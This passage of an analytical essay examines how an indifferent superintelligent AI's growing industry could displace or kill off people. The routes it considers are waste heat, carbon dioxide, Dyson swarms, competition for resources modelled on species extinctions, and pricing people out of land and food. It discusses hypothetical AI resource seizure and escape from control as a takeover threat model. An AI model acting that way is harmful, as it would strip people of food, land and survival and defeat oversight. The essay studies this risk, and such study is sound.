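Slower machines would also have to outpace regrowth. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year. The range is wide because nobody knows how strongly plants would respond to the extra carbon dioxide. He also describes a "grey dust" of airborne robots that feed on air and sunlight. A thick enough layer could kill plants without touching them, by blocking their light.

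### Air and rock

If machines burned coal, the carbon dioxide would do more damage than the waste heat. At 1,200 terawatts they would burn about 1.4 trillion tonnes of coal a year. That much coal contains roughly a trillion tonnes of carbon, and the atmosphere now holds about 900 billion. Atmospheric carbon dioxide could therefore double in about a year, or a little more slowly if the oceans absorbed some of it.

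At that rate, the world's coal resources, which Nachtrieb and Smith put at 20.8 trillion tonnes, would last about 15 years. If machines could mine and burn all of it, and the carbon stayed in the air, carbon dioxide levels would rise about seventeenfold, a little more than four doublings. At 3 degrees for each doubling, the Earth would warm by about 12 degrees. Waste heat would stop when the machines stopped, but much of this warming would last for thousands of years after the coal ran out.

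There would still be plenty of oxygen to breathe. Burning all that coal would use 3 to 4 per cent of the oxygen in the air, and burning every living thing would use just over 0.1 per cent.

Other kinds of pollution depend less on how much energy industry uses, so it is harder to estimate when their effects would occur. In the late 1980s, the world made only about a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons a year, but these gases still thinned the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out because more ultraviolet light would cause skin cancer and damage crops. An AI indifferent to human health and food would have much less reason to stop making them, though ultraviolet light also damages plastics. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in high-voltage equipment, traps more than 20,000 times as much heat over a century as the same weight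 of carbon dioxide. It leaks in small amounts today, but an electrical industry a thousand times larger could leak far more.

Mining would damage the surface long before it used up the crust. Binder estimates that copper ore in an economy ten times the present size would be less than a third as rich as today's. If that economy also used ten times as much copper, miners would have to dig up about 33 times as much ore and leave nearly all of it behind as crushed rock, which can leak acid and metals into rivers.

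Industry could become very large without digging deep. A solar panel weighs perhaps 10 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a layer of rock 4 millimetres thick. Stripping the top kilometre from all land would reach the heat limit. Even at only a megajoule per kilogram, about a twentieth of the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel, processing the rock would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a century.

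Taking the whole planet apart is even further off. Overcoming the Earth's gravity would require more than 2 × 10³² joules. The Earth takes over 50 million years to absorb that much energy from sunlight, though the Sun emits it in about a week. An AI would therefore probably need to build an enormous power supply in space before it could use the whole Earth as raw material.

### A swarm around the Sun

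Such a power supply might be a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. How much it would dim the Earth depends partly on how the collectors are arranged. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) estimates that small collectors in random orbits would block a share of the starlight equal to:

1 − e^(−*a*)

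Here *a* is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of a sphere at their distance from the Sun. Collectors with 1 per cent of the sphere's area would block about 1 per cent of the light. If their total area equalled the sphere's, they would block only 63 per cent, because many would shade one another. They would need three times the sphere's area to block 95 per cent.

Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once an AI has enclosed the Sun. It would freeze if the AI stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere. But if the collectors used the energy themselves, they would have to release it as heat. If they were inside the Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive roughly as much power as before, now as infrared. The Earth might then stay warm in the dark, but plants would still die because they can't live on infrared from cool machinery.

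A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but some of its heat would reach the Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considers a partial sphere of solar cells at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. It would generate 4 per cent of the Sun's power, nearly 800 billion times what humanity uses now, and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. Industry could therefore grow enormously without making the Earth uninhabitable if it were in the right place, but an AI might not make the effort to put it there.

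### Which damage would come first

The table assumes that each kind of industry doubles every year. The higher figure for 6 degrees comes from the heat formula alone, and the lower one includes further warming from water vapour and melting ice. The last three temperature and ocean thresholds could also come somewhat earlier than shown.

| What happens | Power in use, in terawatts | Doublings from today's 20 terawatts |
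|---|---|---|
| Solar panels need as much land as all crops do | 640 | 5 |
| Coal has doubled the carbon dioxide in the air | about 800 | 5 to 6 |
| Waste heat reaches 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 | 6 |
| Solar panels need as much area as all land | 6,000 | 8 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 degrees | 4,000 to 10,000 | 8 to 9 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 12 degrees | about 21,000 | 10 |
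| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42 degrees | about 88,000 | 12 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | about 220,000 | 13 |
| A Dyson swarm takes half the Sun's light | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 43 |

The main danger depends on the source of power. With solar panels on the ground it is the loss of land, with coal it is carbon dioxide, and with nuclear or beamed power it is heat. Switching sources would let an industry on Earth double only a few more times. Moving into space would allow far more growth, but the industry would first have to grow large enough on Earth to build factories elsewhere.

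Pollution isn't in the table because it doesn't keep pace with energy use. It could do serious harm earlier than anything listed, but most pollutants would probably harm some regions much more than others.

### Who could survive

Losing the farmland would starve most people, but not necessarily everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for all of humanity. If crops grown under lamps turned 1 per cent of the electricity into food, each person would need 10 kilowatts. Feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, four times the energy humanity uses now. Feeding a million people would take only 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. The same method would work if a Dyson swarm blocked the sunlight.

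On its own, warming of 6 or even 12 degrees would also cause mass death rather than extinction. Harvests would fail in much of the world and the tropics might become deadly, but some people could move towards the poles or live in cooled buildings.

At 42 degrees of warming, hardly anyone could live outdoors. A sealed, cooled shelter would still be possible, but its occupants would have to maintain it without spare parts from an outside economy. Unlike survivors of an asteroid impact, they couldn't wait for conditions to improve, because the heat would last as long as the AI's machines kept running. If a shelter held out for a century and then failed, that would still count as extinction under Redwood Research's definition, which allows 300 years.

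Once the surface reached the boiling point of water, even deep shelters would probably fail. A hundred metres of rock could keep out most of the heat for decades, but it would also trap heat from the occupants' bodies and equipment. The occupants would need a cooling system that could release this heat into surroundings hotter than boiling water. An AI indifferent to people could build one but would have no reason to do so.

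The physical damage would therefore threaten everyone only at about twelve doublings, unless the machines also took the power and materials that shelters needed. At one doubling a year, that point would come only three years after warming reached 6 degrees. Machines might not expand that far on Earth, because chips and engines work less well in hot surroundings. But an AI could offset the waste heat with shades in space, which would keep its machines cool without helping people. At 10,000 terawatts, it would have to block about 8 per cent of the sunlight, and many plants would survive. At 121,000 terawatts, waste heat alone would keep the Earth at its present temperature, so the AI would have to block all the sunlight to prevent warming.

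## How species die out when another species takes what they live on

Human industry has ruined the surroundings of some species and taken the land, water and food they lived on, usually without anyone wishing them harm. An AI's industry might do the same to people. These cases are the closest thing we have to direct evidence of what happens to living things when something far more powerful disregards them.

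### Ants and gorillas

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2015 answers to Reddit users' questions about AI. Hawking asked readers to imagine that they were in charge of a hydroelectric project and were about to flood a valley with an anthill in it. They would flood the valley even though they had nothing against ants. He didn't want people to end up in the ants' position.

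Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses gorillas as its example instead. The ancestors of gorillas about ten million years ago were also the ancestors of humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future except the one people allow them. Butterick, in *Domination*, suggests that Russell chose gorillas because we see them as intelligent and feel some kinship with them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, also argues, without the gorilla example, that intelligence gives us power over other species, so if we build something more intelligent, we will have to keep power over it forever.

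The two comparisons support different claims. The ants die as a by-product, as people do in the argument about resources, but the dam drowns only one colony and the species survives. The gorillas illustrate disempowerment. Probably more than 300,000 remain, and hunting and disease threaten them more immediately than hunger does. Mountain gorillas have increased to just over 1,000 because rangers and vets look after them. Neither comparison involves a whole species dying out because another species used up what it needed.

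Critics have mostly attacked the idea that intelligence brings dominance. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists several objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense, and that people may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than a human" means little. Russell replies, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but that this hasn't helped them.

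The objection about culture is a good one, but it offers little comfort because, as Carlsmith points out, AIs could also form groups and use technology. The argument about resources also doesn't depend on whether people became powerful through intelligence or culture, since a dam they build floods the same valley either way.

A biologist raised a more serious objection with Hawking, much like LeCun and Pinker's, that an AI need not share the drives that evolution gave living things. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a similar complaint from the sceptic Michael Shermer. Hawking agreed that an AI could in principle have any goals, but cited Omohundro's argument that resources help with nearly all of them. So the biologist was right that we can't learn from ecology whether an AI would want resources, though we can learn what tends to happen to species living alongside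 something that does.

### Starving a rival without touching it

Ecologists call it "exploitative competition" when one species harms another by using up a resource they share, rather than by attacking the other species. Leopards go hungry where lions have eaten the antelope, and seedlings die in the shade of a tall tree.

In the early 1980s the American ecologist David Tilman worked out which species wins such a contest. Suppose a species of algae lives on phosphate in a lake. When there is plenty of phosphate, the algae multiply at their maximum rate, *g*. When it is scarce, they multiply more slowly, and *K* is the level of phosphate at which they reach half their maximum rate. They also die at a rate *m*. At a phosphate level *R*, the population therefore grows at a rate of:

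*gR*/(*K* + *R*) − *m*

As the algae multiply, they use up phosphate and their growth slows. The population stops growing when births only just replace deaths, which happens at a level that Tilman called *R**:

*R** = *mK*/(*g* − *m*)

A species can't survive for long below its own *R**. If two species depend on the same phosphate, the one with the lower *R** keeps multiplying after the other has stopped and lowers the phosphate to a level at which the other dies out.

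In one example, a species has a maximum growth rate of 1 per day, a *K* of 10 and a death rate of 0.2, so its *R** is 0.2 × 10/0.8, or 2.5. A second species has a maximum growth rate of only 0.8, but its *K* is 4 and its death rate is 0.1, so its *R** is 0.57. The table gives their growth rates as the phosphate runs down.

| Phosphate level | Daily growth of the first species | Daily growth of the second species |
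|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.57 | −0.15 | 0 |

The first species grows slightly faster while phosphate is abundant, but the second grows faster once the level falls below about 55. By the time the phosphate has settled at 0.57, the first species' population is halving roughly every five days. The second species starves the first solely by consuming phosphate, and would have done so even if it had started with far smaller numbers.

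Two rivals can coexist on two resources only if each is better at living on a low level of a different one, and each uses relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth. Tilman found this in two kinds of algae, one better at living on little phosphate and the other on little silicate. Rivals may also coexist if the supply rises and falls, so that each does best at different times, or if the weaker one has a refuge that the stronger can't reach. A predator can also reverse the result. If it ate enough of the second species to raise that species' death rate from 0.1 to 0.31, the species' *R** would rise above 2.5 and the first species would win.

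Experiments with plankton have mostly agreed with Tilman's rule, but ecologists have tested it less often in other settings. Applied to people and machines, it suggests that the side that fights better or grows faster won't necessarily win. People need food, clean water and tolerable temperatures, while machines need electricity, metals and cooling, so the two compete mainly for sunlit land and fresh water. There would be farmland left for people if a shortage of something only machines use, such as advanced chips, stopped the machines' growth early, but there might be none if they ran short of land first.

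The rule fits land less well than phosphate, though, because whoever occupies a field can keep others out, while phosphate mixes through the water and no alga can keep it from the rest. People occupy nearly all the farmland now, so machines would have to buy it, seize it or be given it. Algal cells also divide whenever they can, whereas an AI could plan ahead and stop while plenty was left. It could also strip a resource beyond the point where its industry gained anything, if its goal made that worthwhile.

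### How much people have taken

Ecologists measure our own share of the planet's plant growth as the human appropriation of net primary production. *Product level dataset on embodied human appropriation of net primary production* (Roux, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a comparison between the plant growth left in an ecosystem after harvest and what natural vegetation would have produced there. Suppose a forest would grow 100 tonnes of plant matter a year, and the wheat field that replaced it grows 80, of which the farmer takes 50. That leaves 30 tonnes for everything else, so people have appropriated 70 per cent of what the forest would have grown, made up of the 50 tonnes harvested and the 20 that never grew.

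Krausmann and colleagues (2013) calculated that people's share of plant growth on land rose from 13 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005. Other estimates are higher. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites 33 per cent, with 60 to 100 per cent in some regions, and *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* puts it at about 40 per cent. Much of the gap comes from differences in what is counted. A narrow definition includes only the plants that people eat or burn and those their animals eat, while a broad one includes everything that grows on land people manage.

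All these figures leave more than half of plant growth for other species, which helps explain why most of them survive. Krausmann and colleagues also found that humanity's share doubled while the human population grew nearly fourfold and the economy 17-fold. The economy could grow much faster than its demand for plants because farmers got more from each field, largely by using fertiliser and fossil fuels. This is a reason to doubt that an enormous industry must take land in proportion to its size. But the saving came from growing crops more efficiently, and an industry that relied on today's solar panels would still need roughly twice the area each time it doubled.

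The effect on animals is easiest to see in their total mass. In the census of living matter by Bar-On and colleagues, people and their livestock make up about 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and wild mammals the other 4 per cent. Greenspoon and colleagues updated the estimate in 2023, putting people at about 390 million tonnes, livestock at 630 million, wild mammals in the sea at 40 million and wild mammals on land at 20 million. The world's pet and stray dogs together weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

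In a later study, Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since 1850. Much of this loss came from whaling, which is a poor model for indifference because people killed the whales for profit. Even so, nearly all the species survive in smaller numbers, which shows how far displacement can go without causing extinction.

On land, the main cause of decline today is habitat loss. A 2019 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity research, found that changes in land use had harmed land and freshwater ecosystems more than anything else since 1970. Jaureguiberry and colleagues (2022) compared causes across many studies and also ranked changes in land and sea use highest, followed by hunting, fishing and logging, and then pollution. Taking living space therefore does more damage than deliberate killing, as we would expect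 from the argument about resources. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that in 2020 the mass of human-made things, such as concrete and metal, passed that of all living things. This is weak evidence of harm, since a heavy building may stand on a small plot.

### The paddlefish and the dam

The Chinese paddlefish was one of the largest freshwater fish in the world, growing to several metres long. It hatched in the upper Yangtze, drifted downstream to feed, and swam back up years later to breed. In the 1970s fishermen were still catching about 25 tonnes a year.

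China began building the Gezhouba Dam across the river around the end of 1970, to generate electricity and improve navigation. Engineers closed the channel in January 1981. The dam had no passage for fish, so adults downstream could no longer reach the spawning grounds. In 1989 the government gave the paddlefish its highest level of legal protection, but the dam still blocked the river. People reported about 200 sightings after the channel closed. The last came in January 2003, when fishermen near Yibin caught one by accident. Scientists attached a tracking device, released the fish and soon lost the signal.

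Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated from the record of sightings that by about 1993 there were too few paddlefish to sustain the population, and that the species died out between 2005 and 2010. A survey of the river in 2017 and 2018 found 332 species of fish but no paddlefish, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared it extinct in 2022.

As in Hawking's anthill example, nobody built the dam to do harm, but here a whole species died out. The people in charge eventually tried to save it. Overfishing, as well as the dam, helped to destroy the population. The dam harmed the paddlefish by cutting the route between two places they needed, not by using up their food or water, and many adults lived for years in a river where they could no longer breed. By the time biologists could be sure of the decline, they could probably do little about it.

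The same dam also blocked the Chinese sturgeon, which began to spawn in a much smaller stretch of river just below it. The sturgeon is critically endangered but has survived so far, with the help of hatchery-bred fish. Small differences in how flexible a species is can therefore determine whether a project wipes it out or only reduces its numbers.

### The butterfly and the building plots

The Xerces blue lived only on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars fed on lupine and deerweed. In the nineteenth century the dunes covered most of the west of the city. Builders levelled them for streets and houses, and from the 1870s gardeners planted over part of them to make Golden Gate Park. In 1875 the entomologist Hans Hermann Behr complained in a letter that the butterfly's former habitat had become building lots. He thought it was extinct near the city.

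He was more than sixty years too early. A few colonies survived, the last of them on the Presidio, an army base at the northern tip of the city, where builders had left some of the sand undisturbed. Collectors took the last specimens there in the early 1940s. Nobody knows what killed that colony. It may have been too small, or foreign ants may have driven out the native ants that tended the caterpillars.

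The butterfly's extinction fits the argument more closely than the paddlefish's. The city was built over the land where the butterfly lived, nobody gained from its death, and most of the people who moved into the new houses had probably never noticed it. But the butterfly had nowhere else to go, because its whole range would have fitted inside one large city and it ate only a few kinds of plant.

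### Why most species are still here

Records show that people have wiped out a smaller share of other species than we should expect if powerful neighbours usually wiped out the weak by accident. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found 989 extinctions since 1500 among the 163,022 species that the IUCN has assessed, or 0.6 per cent. They also counted 102 extinct genera (groups of closely related species), or 0.45 per cent of those assessed. Birds and mammals fared worst, but lost less than 2 per cent of their genera. About three-quarters of species disappeared in the great mass extinctions, and Wiens told Science News, in *A sixth mass extinction?*, that recent losses are "nowhere close" to that.

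Other scientists describe the same five centuries as a catastrophe, partly because they calculate the losses differently. A loss of 0.6 per cent over 500 years is about 12 species per million each year. Without people, the rate would be between 0.1 and 1, so even this low count is at least twelve times the natural rate. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a much higher estimate of 150 to 260 per million each year, which would mean that 7.5 to 13 per cent of species had died out. The higher figures allow for unrecorded extinctions, which must be numerous, particularly among snails and insects that nobody monitors. Even by these figures, at least 87 per cent of species have survived 500 years alongside an indifferent or hostile humanity.

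The causes of extinction also fit the argument less well than the two cases above suggest. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes a companion study in which Saban and Wiens analysed 912 extinctions. Most of the species lived only on islands, and many died out because of introduced animals such as rats, pigs and goats. In the study of genera, 76 per cent of the extinct genera lived only on islands, although islands hold about a fifth of species. Most of the other extinct genera lived in fresh water.

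A rat that eats the eggs of a flightless bird isn't competing with it for land. These extinctions support one part of the analogy, that a species can be wiped out without malice, since most of the sailors who let rats ashore meant the birds no harm. They provide little evidence about what happens when an industry uses up energy or space. Habitat loss was the most important cause of extinctions on continents, but far fewer species died out there than on islands.

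Extinctions have also slowed while industry has grown. More genera died out in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s than in any other decades. Humanity's energy use has risen more than tenfold since then, so extinctions don't have to rise in step with it. Wiens partly attributes the slowdown to conservation, which works when people spend money on it. Another reason is that many of the most vulnerable island species had already died out.

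This is reason to doubt simple projections from the past, but it doesn't justify much confidence about the future. The paddlefish survived for a decade or so after it could no longer recover, and other species may now be in the same position. About a fifth of plant species are threatened. Saban and Wiens warn that past extinctions are a poor guide to present danger, because the main threat has shifted from rats on islands to habitat destruction on the mainland. Saban thinks we may not yet have seen the kinds of effects that biodiversity loss could have.

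Some species have benefited greatly from human industry. Rats, pigeons and cockroaches live on what people throw away, and cattle, chickens and wheat are far more numerous than they would be without farmers. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses such relationships to argue against picking only the worst analogies. In Bostrom's fable, sparrows want to raise an owl as their servant, and the reader is meant to guess that the owl will eat them. But species also live together in ways that benefit both, and the essay treats the choice between these analogies as a question of how likely each is.

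Neither way of thriving would be very secure for people living beside machines. City rats get by because humans are animals too and leave behind food that rats can eat. A machine economy would leave behind heat and scrap, which people can't eat. Livestock thrive only while they are useful, and working horses stopped being useful after the motor car arrived. Livestock can also be numerous and still live badly, as battery hens do.

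People also protect some species, such as mountain gorillas. In 2024 conservationists released silvery blues, a close relative of the Xerces blue, on restored dunes in the Presidio because they cared about the butterflies or the dunes. The number of extinctions is low partly because people cared, so it is misleadingly reassuring about an AI that doesn't care. We don't know how many more species would have died out if people had been entirely indifferent.

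### People are harder to displace than butterflies

There are over eight billion people, and they live on every continent, so a single dam or city can't remove everything they depend on. Species with small ranges die out far more readily, so human extinction should be much less likely than the Xerces blue's extinction would suggest.

Even a very large population can die out. In the 1870s the Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of perhaps trillions of insects over the American West, and within about thirty years it was extinct. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood has argued that the locusts withdrew between outbreaks to a few river valleys, where settlers unknowingly ploughed up their eggs. If he is right, the species died out because all of it depended on a small area.

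People live across much of the world, but nearly all of them depend on cropland, and there are only about 2,000 square metres of it per person. An industry of the size discussed earlier would affect every continent at once. The wide human range therefore protects people well against local projects but only weakly against global heat.

People can also invent ways to survive, such as growing food under lamps or cooling their shelters, and they can move, whereas paddlefish could not build a channel around the dam. People can also see trouble coming. In an interview reported in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said that chimpanzees can't understand how people might make them extinct, because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons. He thinks we may be just as unable to understand the danger from a superintelligence. This may be true of its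 weapons, but people can understand the danger of solar panels covering a wheat field. They could notice that kind of danger early and might object while they still had the power to do something about it.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) cites the Neanderthals as a warning against relying on cleverness. About 40,000 years ago, they shared Europe with our ancestors, and they could talk, make tools and solve many kinds of problems. They died out wholly or partly because of our ancestors, though archaeologists still disagree about how much was due to competition, violence, climate or the Neanderthals' small numbers. Some Neanderthals also had children with our ancestors, so many people today carry a little of their DNA. Their extinction shows that an inventive species can disappear beside another, but Neanderthals and our ancestors were much more alike than people and machines would be, and Neanderthals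 were much rarer than people are now.

### An AI would not need a living planet

People need soil, pollinating insects, fish and clean water, and they suffer when they damage these too badly, so they have a practical reason to keep other species alive. An AI that ran on solar or nuclear power might need none of these things. It would lose no harvest if the bees died, and it could keep expanding past the point where human industry would have starved its own workers. Of all the differences between an AI and humanity, this is probably the one that most weakens any reassurance we might take from the record of extinctions.

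The same independence could also keep machines away from other species. Farmers have to clear land where crops will grow, which is often where other species live. Machines could work in deserts or in orbit, where they would displace much less, though whether they did would depend on cost.

Another difference is that gorillas had no say in the design of human beings. As Carlsmith notes, people will be able to control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents, and could in principle give them goals that leave room for others. This advantage is much smaller once an AI is free to act and has the wrong goals.

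The pace would also be faster. San Francisco took most of a century to cover its dunes, and the paddlefish was last seen 22 years after a dam closed the river. Those delays gave conservationists time to act, even if they used it badly. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would make the Earth unlivably hot 12 years after matching humanity's present energy use.

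## How people could be priced out of land, energy and food

Machines could also deprive people of food by outbidding them for farmland. This could begin while industry was still far too small to threaten the climate. Nobody would need to seize power, because the machines or their owners would pay for everything they took.

### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this process in his 1999 book *Robot*. He expected robot-run industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and to push the price of all three beyond human reach. People who couldn't afford the necessities of life would then die out. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much larger audience by quoting it in his *Wired* magazine article *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), where he called it "a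 textbook dystopia". In his review of the book, *Progress in Robotics* (2000), the mathematician James Case found little in the history of AI to support Moravec's larger thesis that robots would inherit the Earth.

Moravec's forecast applies to a completely free market, and he pointed out that we don't live in one. He thought governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" on what robots produced, perhaps for a long while. According to Joy, Moravec saw our main job in the twenty-first century as keeping the robot industries cooperative through laws requiring them to be "nice", though he still expected robots to replace us eventually.

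Moravec supported the forecast with a parallel from biology. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, he wrote, placental mammals from the north needed only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all of South America's marsupials. Parts of this look wrong and should be checked against current palaeontology. Animals moved between the continents for millions of years. South America's native hoofed animals, presumably the "deers" he listed as marsupials, were placentals. Its large marsupial-like predators seem to have declined before the northern cats arrived, and about a hundred species of opossum still live in South America. The economic argument does not depend on the parallel, since richer bidders could still outbid people.

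### What trade does and doesn't guarantee

Economists' standard reply to such fears is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
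| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both still get what they wanted, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia is faster at making both, but its advantage is much greater for buns, so it gains by leaving most of the hot dogs to Sylvania.

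If we replace Freedonia with machines and Sylvania with people, it seems to follow that people will always have something worth selling. That may be true, but *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that we can't infer from this how much they will earn, how many jobs there will be or who will get most of the gains.

Suppose each Sylvanian works ten hours a day and needs six hot dogs in buns to stay alive. Without trade, he can make exactly six. At the price above, two buns for a hot dog, he makes ten hot dogs, trades a third of them for buns and has six and two-thirds meals. Then machines start bidding for his land, and he has to pay a rent of two hot dogs a day to keep it. He now gets five and a third meals if he trades and fewer than five if he doesn't, so he starves even though trade still makes him better off.

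The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and the textbook version assumes that both sides stay alive and keep their land either way. Yudkowsky objects to both assumptions. A worker's upkeep can cost more than his work is worth, and when Europeans reached the Americas, trading with the people who lived there was not necessarily more profitable than taking their land.

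### The ceiling on wages

An employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same job. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so suppose engineers eventually build a machine that can do a whole job on that much power. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about five cents a day. If that were the machine's only cost, competition would push the wage for the job towards five cents a day. A human body needs about 120 watts in the form of food, or 2,500 kilocalories a day. Even if food were as cheap as electricity per unit of energy, the wage would buy only a sixth of the food the worker needs.

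Food would cost far more than electricity, because crops use sunlight inefficiently. A field of solar panels delivers 40 watts per square metre, so half a square metre could run the machine. The 2,000 square metres of cropland that now feed an average person could run 4,000 machines. Growing the food under lamps would save land, but it would take 10 kilowatts per person, which is 500 times as much power as the wage would buy.

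No machine today comes close to doing a whole human job on 20 watts. A single advanced AI chip can draw hundreds of watts, and large models run on many chips. Chips and robots also have to be built and replaced. These costs raise the ceiling on wages, and for now they keep many jobs well paid. Counting only electricity, a wage would cover food grown under lamps if the machine that could replace the worker needed more than 10 kilowatts. But engineers can keep making the machine more efficient, and the worker's body will still need 120 watts.

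Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, puts the ceiling into a formal model. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, the most a person can earn is:

*W* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is the computing power needed to do the most demanding work the person can do, and *A* is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of computing power. Wages stay above zero because a worker saves computing power, which always has other uses. But they stop keeping up with economic growth, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

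Restrepo puts the human brain's computing power at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and cites an estimate that the world's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. All human brains together would then make up a negligible share of the world's computing power. By his own figures, this is a long way off. He puts today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, which is probably already out of date, and eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times that capacity.

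Restrepo explains why people wouldn't keep any essential jobs to themselves, even though comparative advantage might suggest they would. If only people grew food, for example, the food supply would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, until it became profitable to use computers to produce food too. People might keep inessential work, such as live performance or hospitality, but at wages below the ceiling, because otherwise machines would take over that work too.

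Even so, Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before such AI existed. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so wages outside the zone couldn't be lower for long. This proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone must compete with the AI economy for other limited resources, which is the case Moravec forecasts. Restrepo thinks the losses would be limited, partly because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in *Discussion*, their comments on his paper. They point out that his results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

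Wages may rise for years before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 working paper, the economist Robin Hanson modelled machines that at first raise wages by making people more productive in the jobs they still do. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found a similar pattern in 2024, with wages dropping suddenly near the end of automation. If these models are right, high wages early in automation would be weak evidence that people were safe.

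### Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people might keep good jobs even if AI became better at all of them, because the AI could be doing something more valuable. In his example, the same computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense to hire the human doctor, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same case by contrasting a person's limited time with an AI's limited computing power.

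The example works only while nobody can add computing power cheaply. If a company could supply another hour of the same AI for $50, it would, and the AI could work as a doctor as well as an engineer. Smith replies that a richer society would always find more uses for AI, so the value of AI in its best use would rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of extra computing power settles at a fixed level. It keeps rising only in a second version, in which AIs also do scientific research and make the whole economy more productive.

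Smith's better argument is that chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that energy isn't the only limit on computing power. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. They add that the processors used for AI have kept improving for longer. Scarce chips could therefore protect wages for some time, but not once automated factories could make chips cheaply.

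*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in conditions so different from today's. Smith himself concedes the most important exception. People don't need chips, but they need energy, and AI's owners might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith wrote that this, rather than job losses, was the real economic danger of AI, and called for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

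Smith and Yudkowsky both accept that workers can earn less than it costs to live. But Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, while Yudkowsky has in mind superintelligences that no government controls.

### What happened to working horses

Both writers use the example of horses. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 20 million, even though railways had taken over long-distance transport. Trains brought more goods into towns, and horses hauled them from the station. Their number peaked at about 26 million around the time of the First World War. Then lorries and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

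The horses could pull as well as ever, and somebody would have hired them at a low enough price. But they had to eat even if their work didn't cover their upkeep, and when their numbers peaked they ate the crops from roughly a quarter of America's harvested farmland. Smith thinks food mattered less than the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after the horses, because food was getting cheaper while land and time had become more valuable for other purposes.

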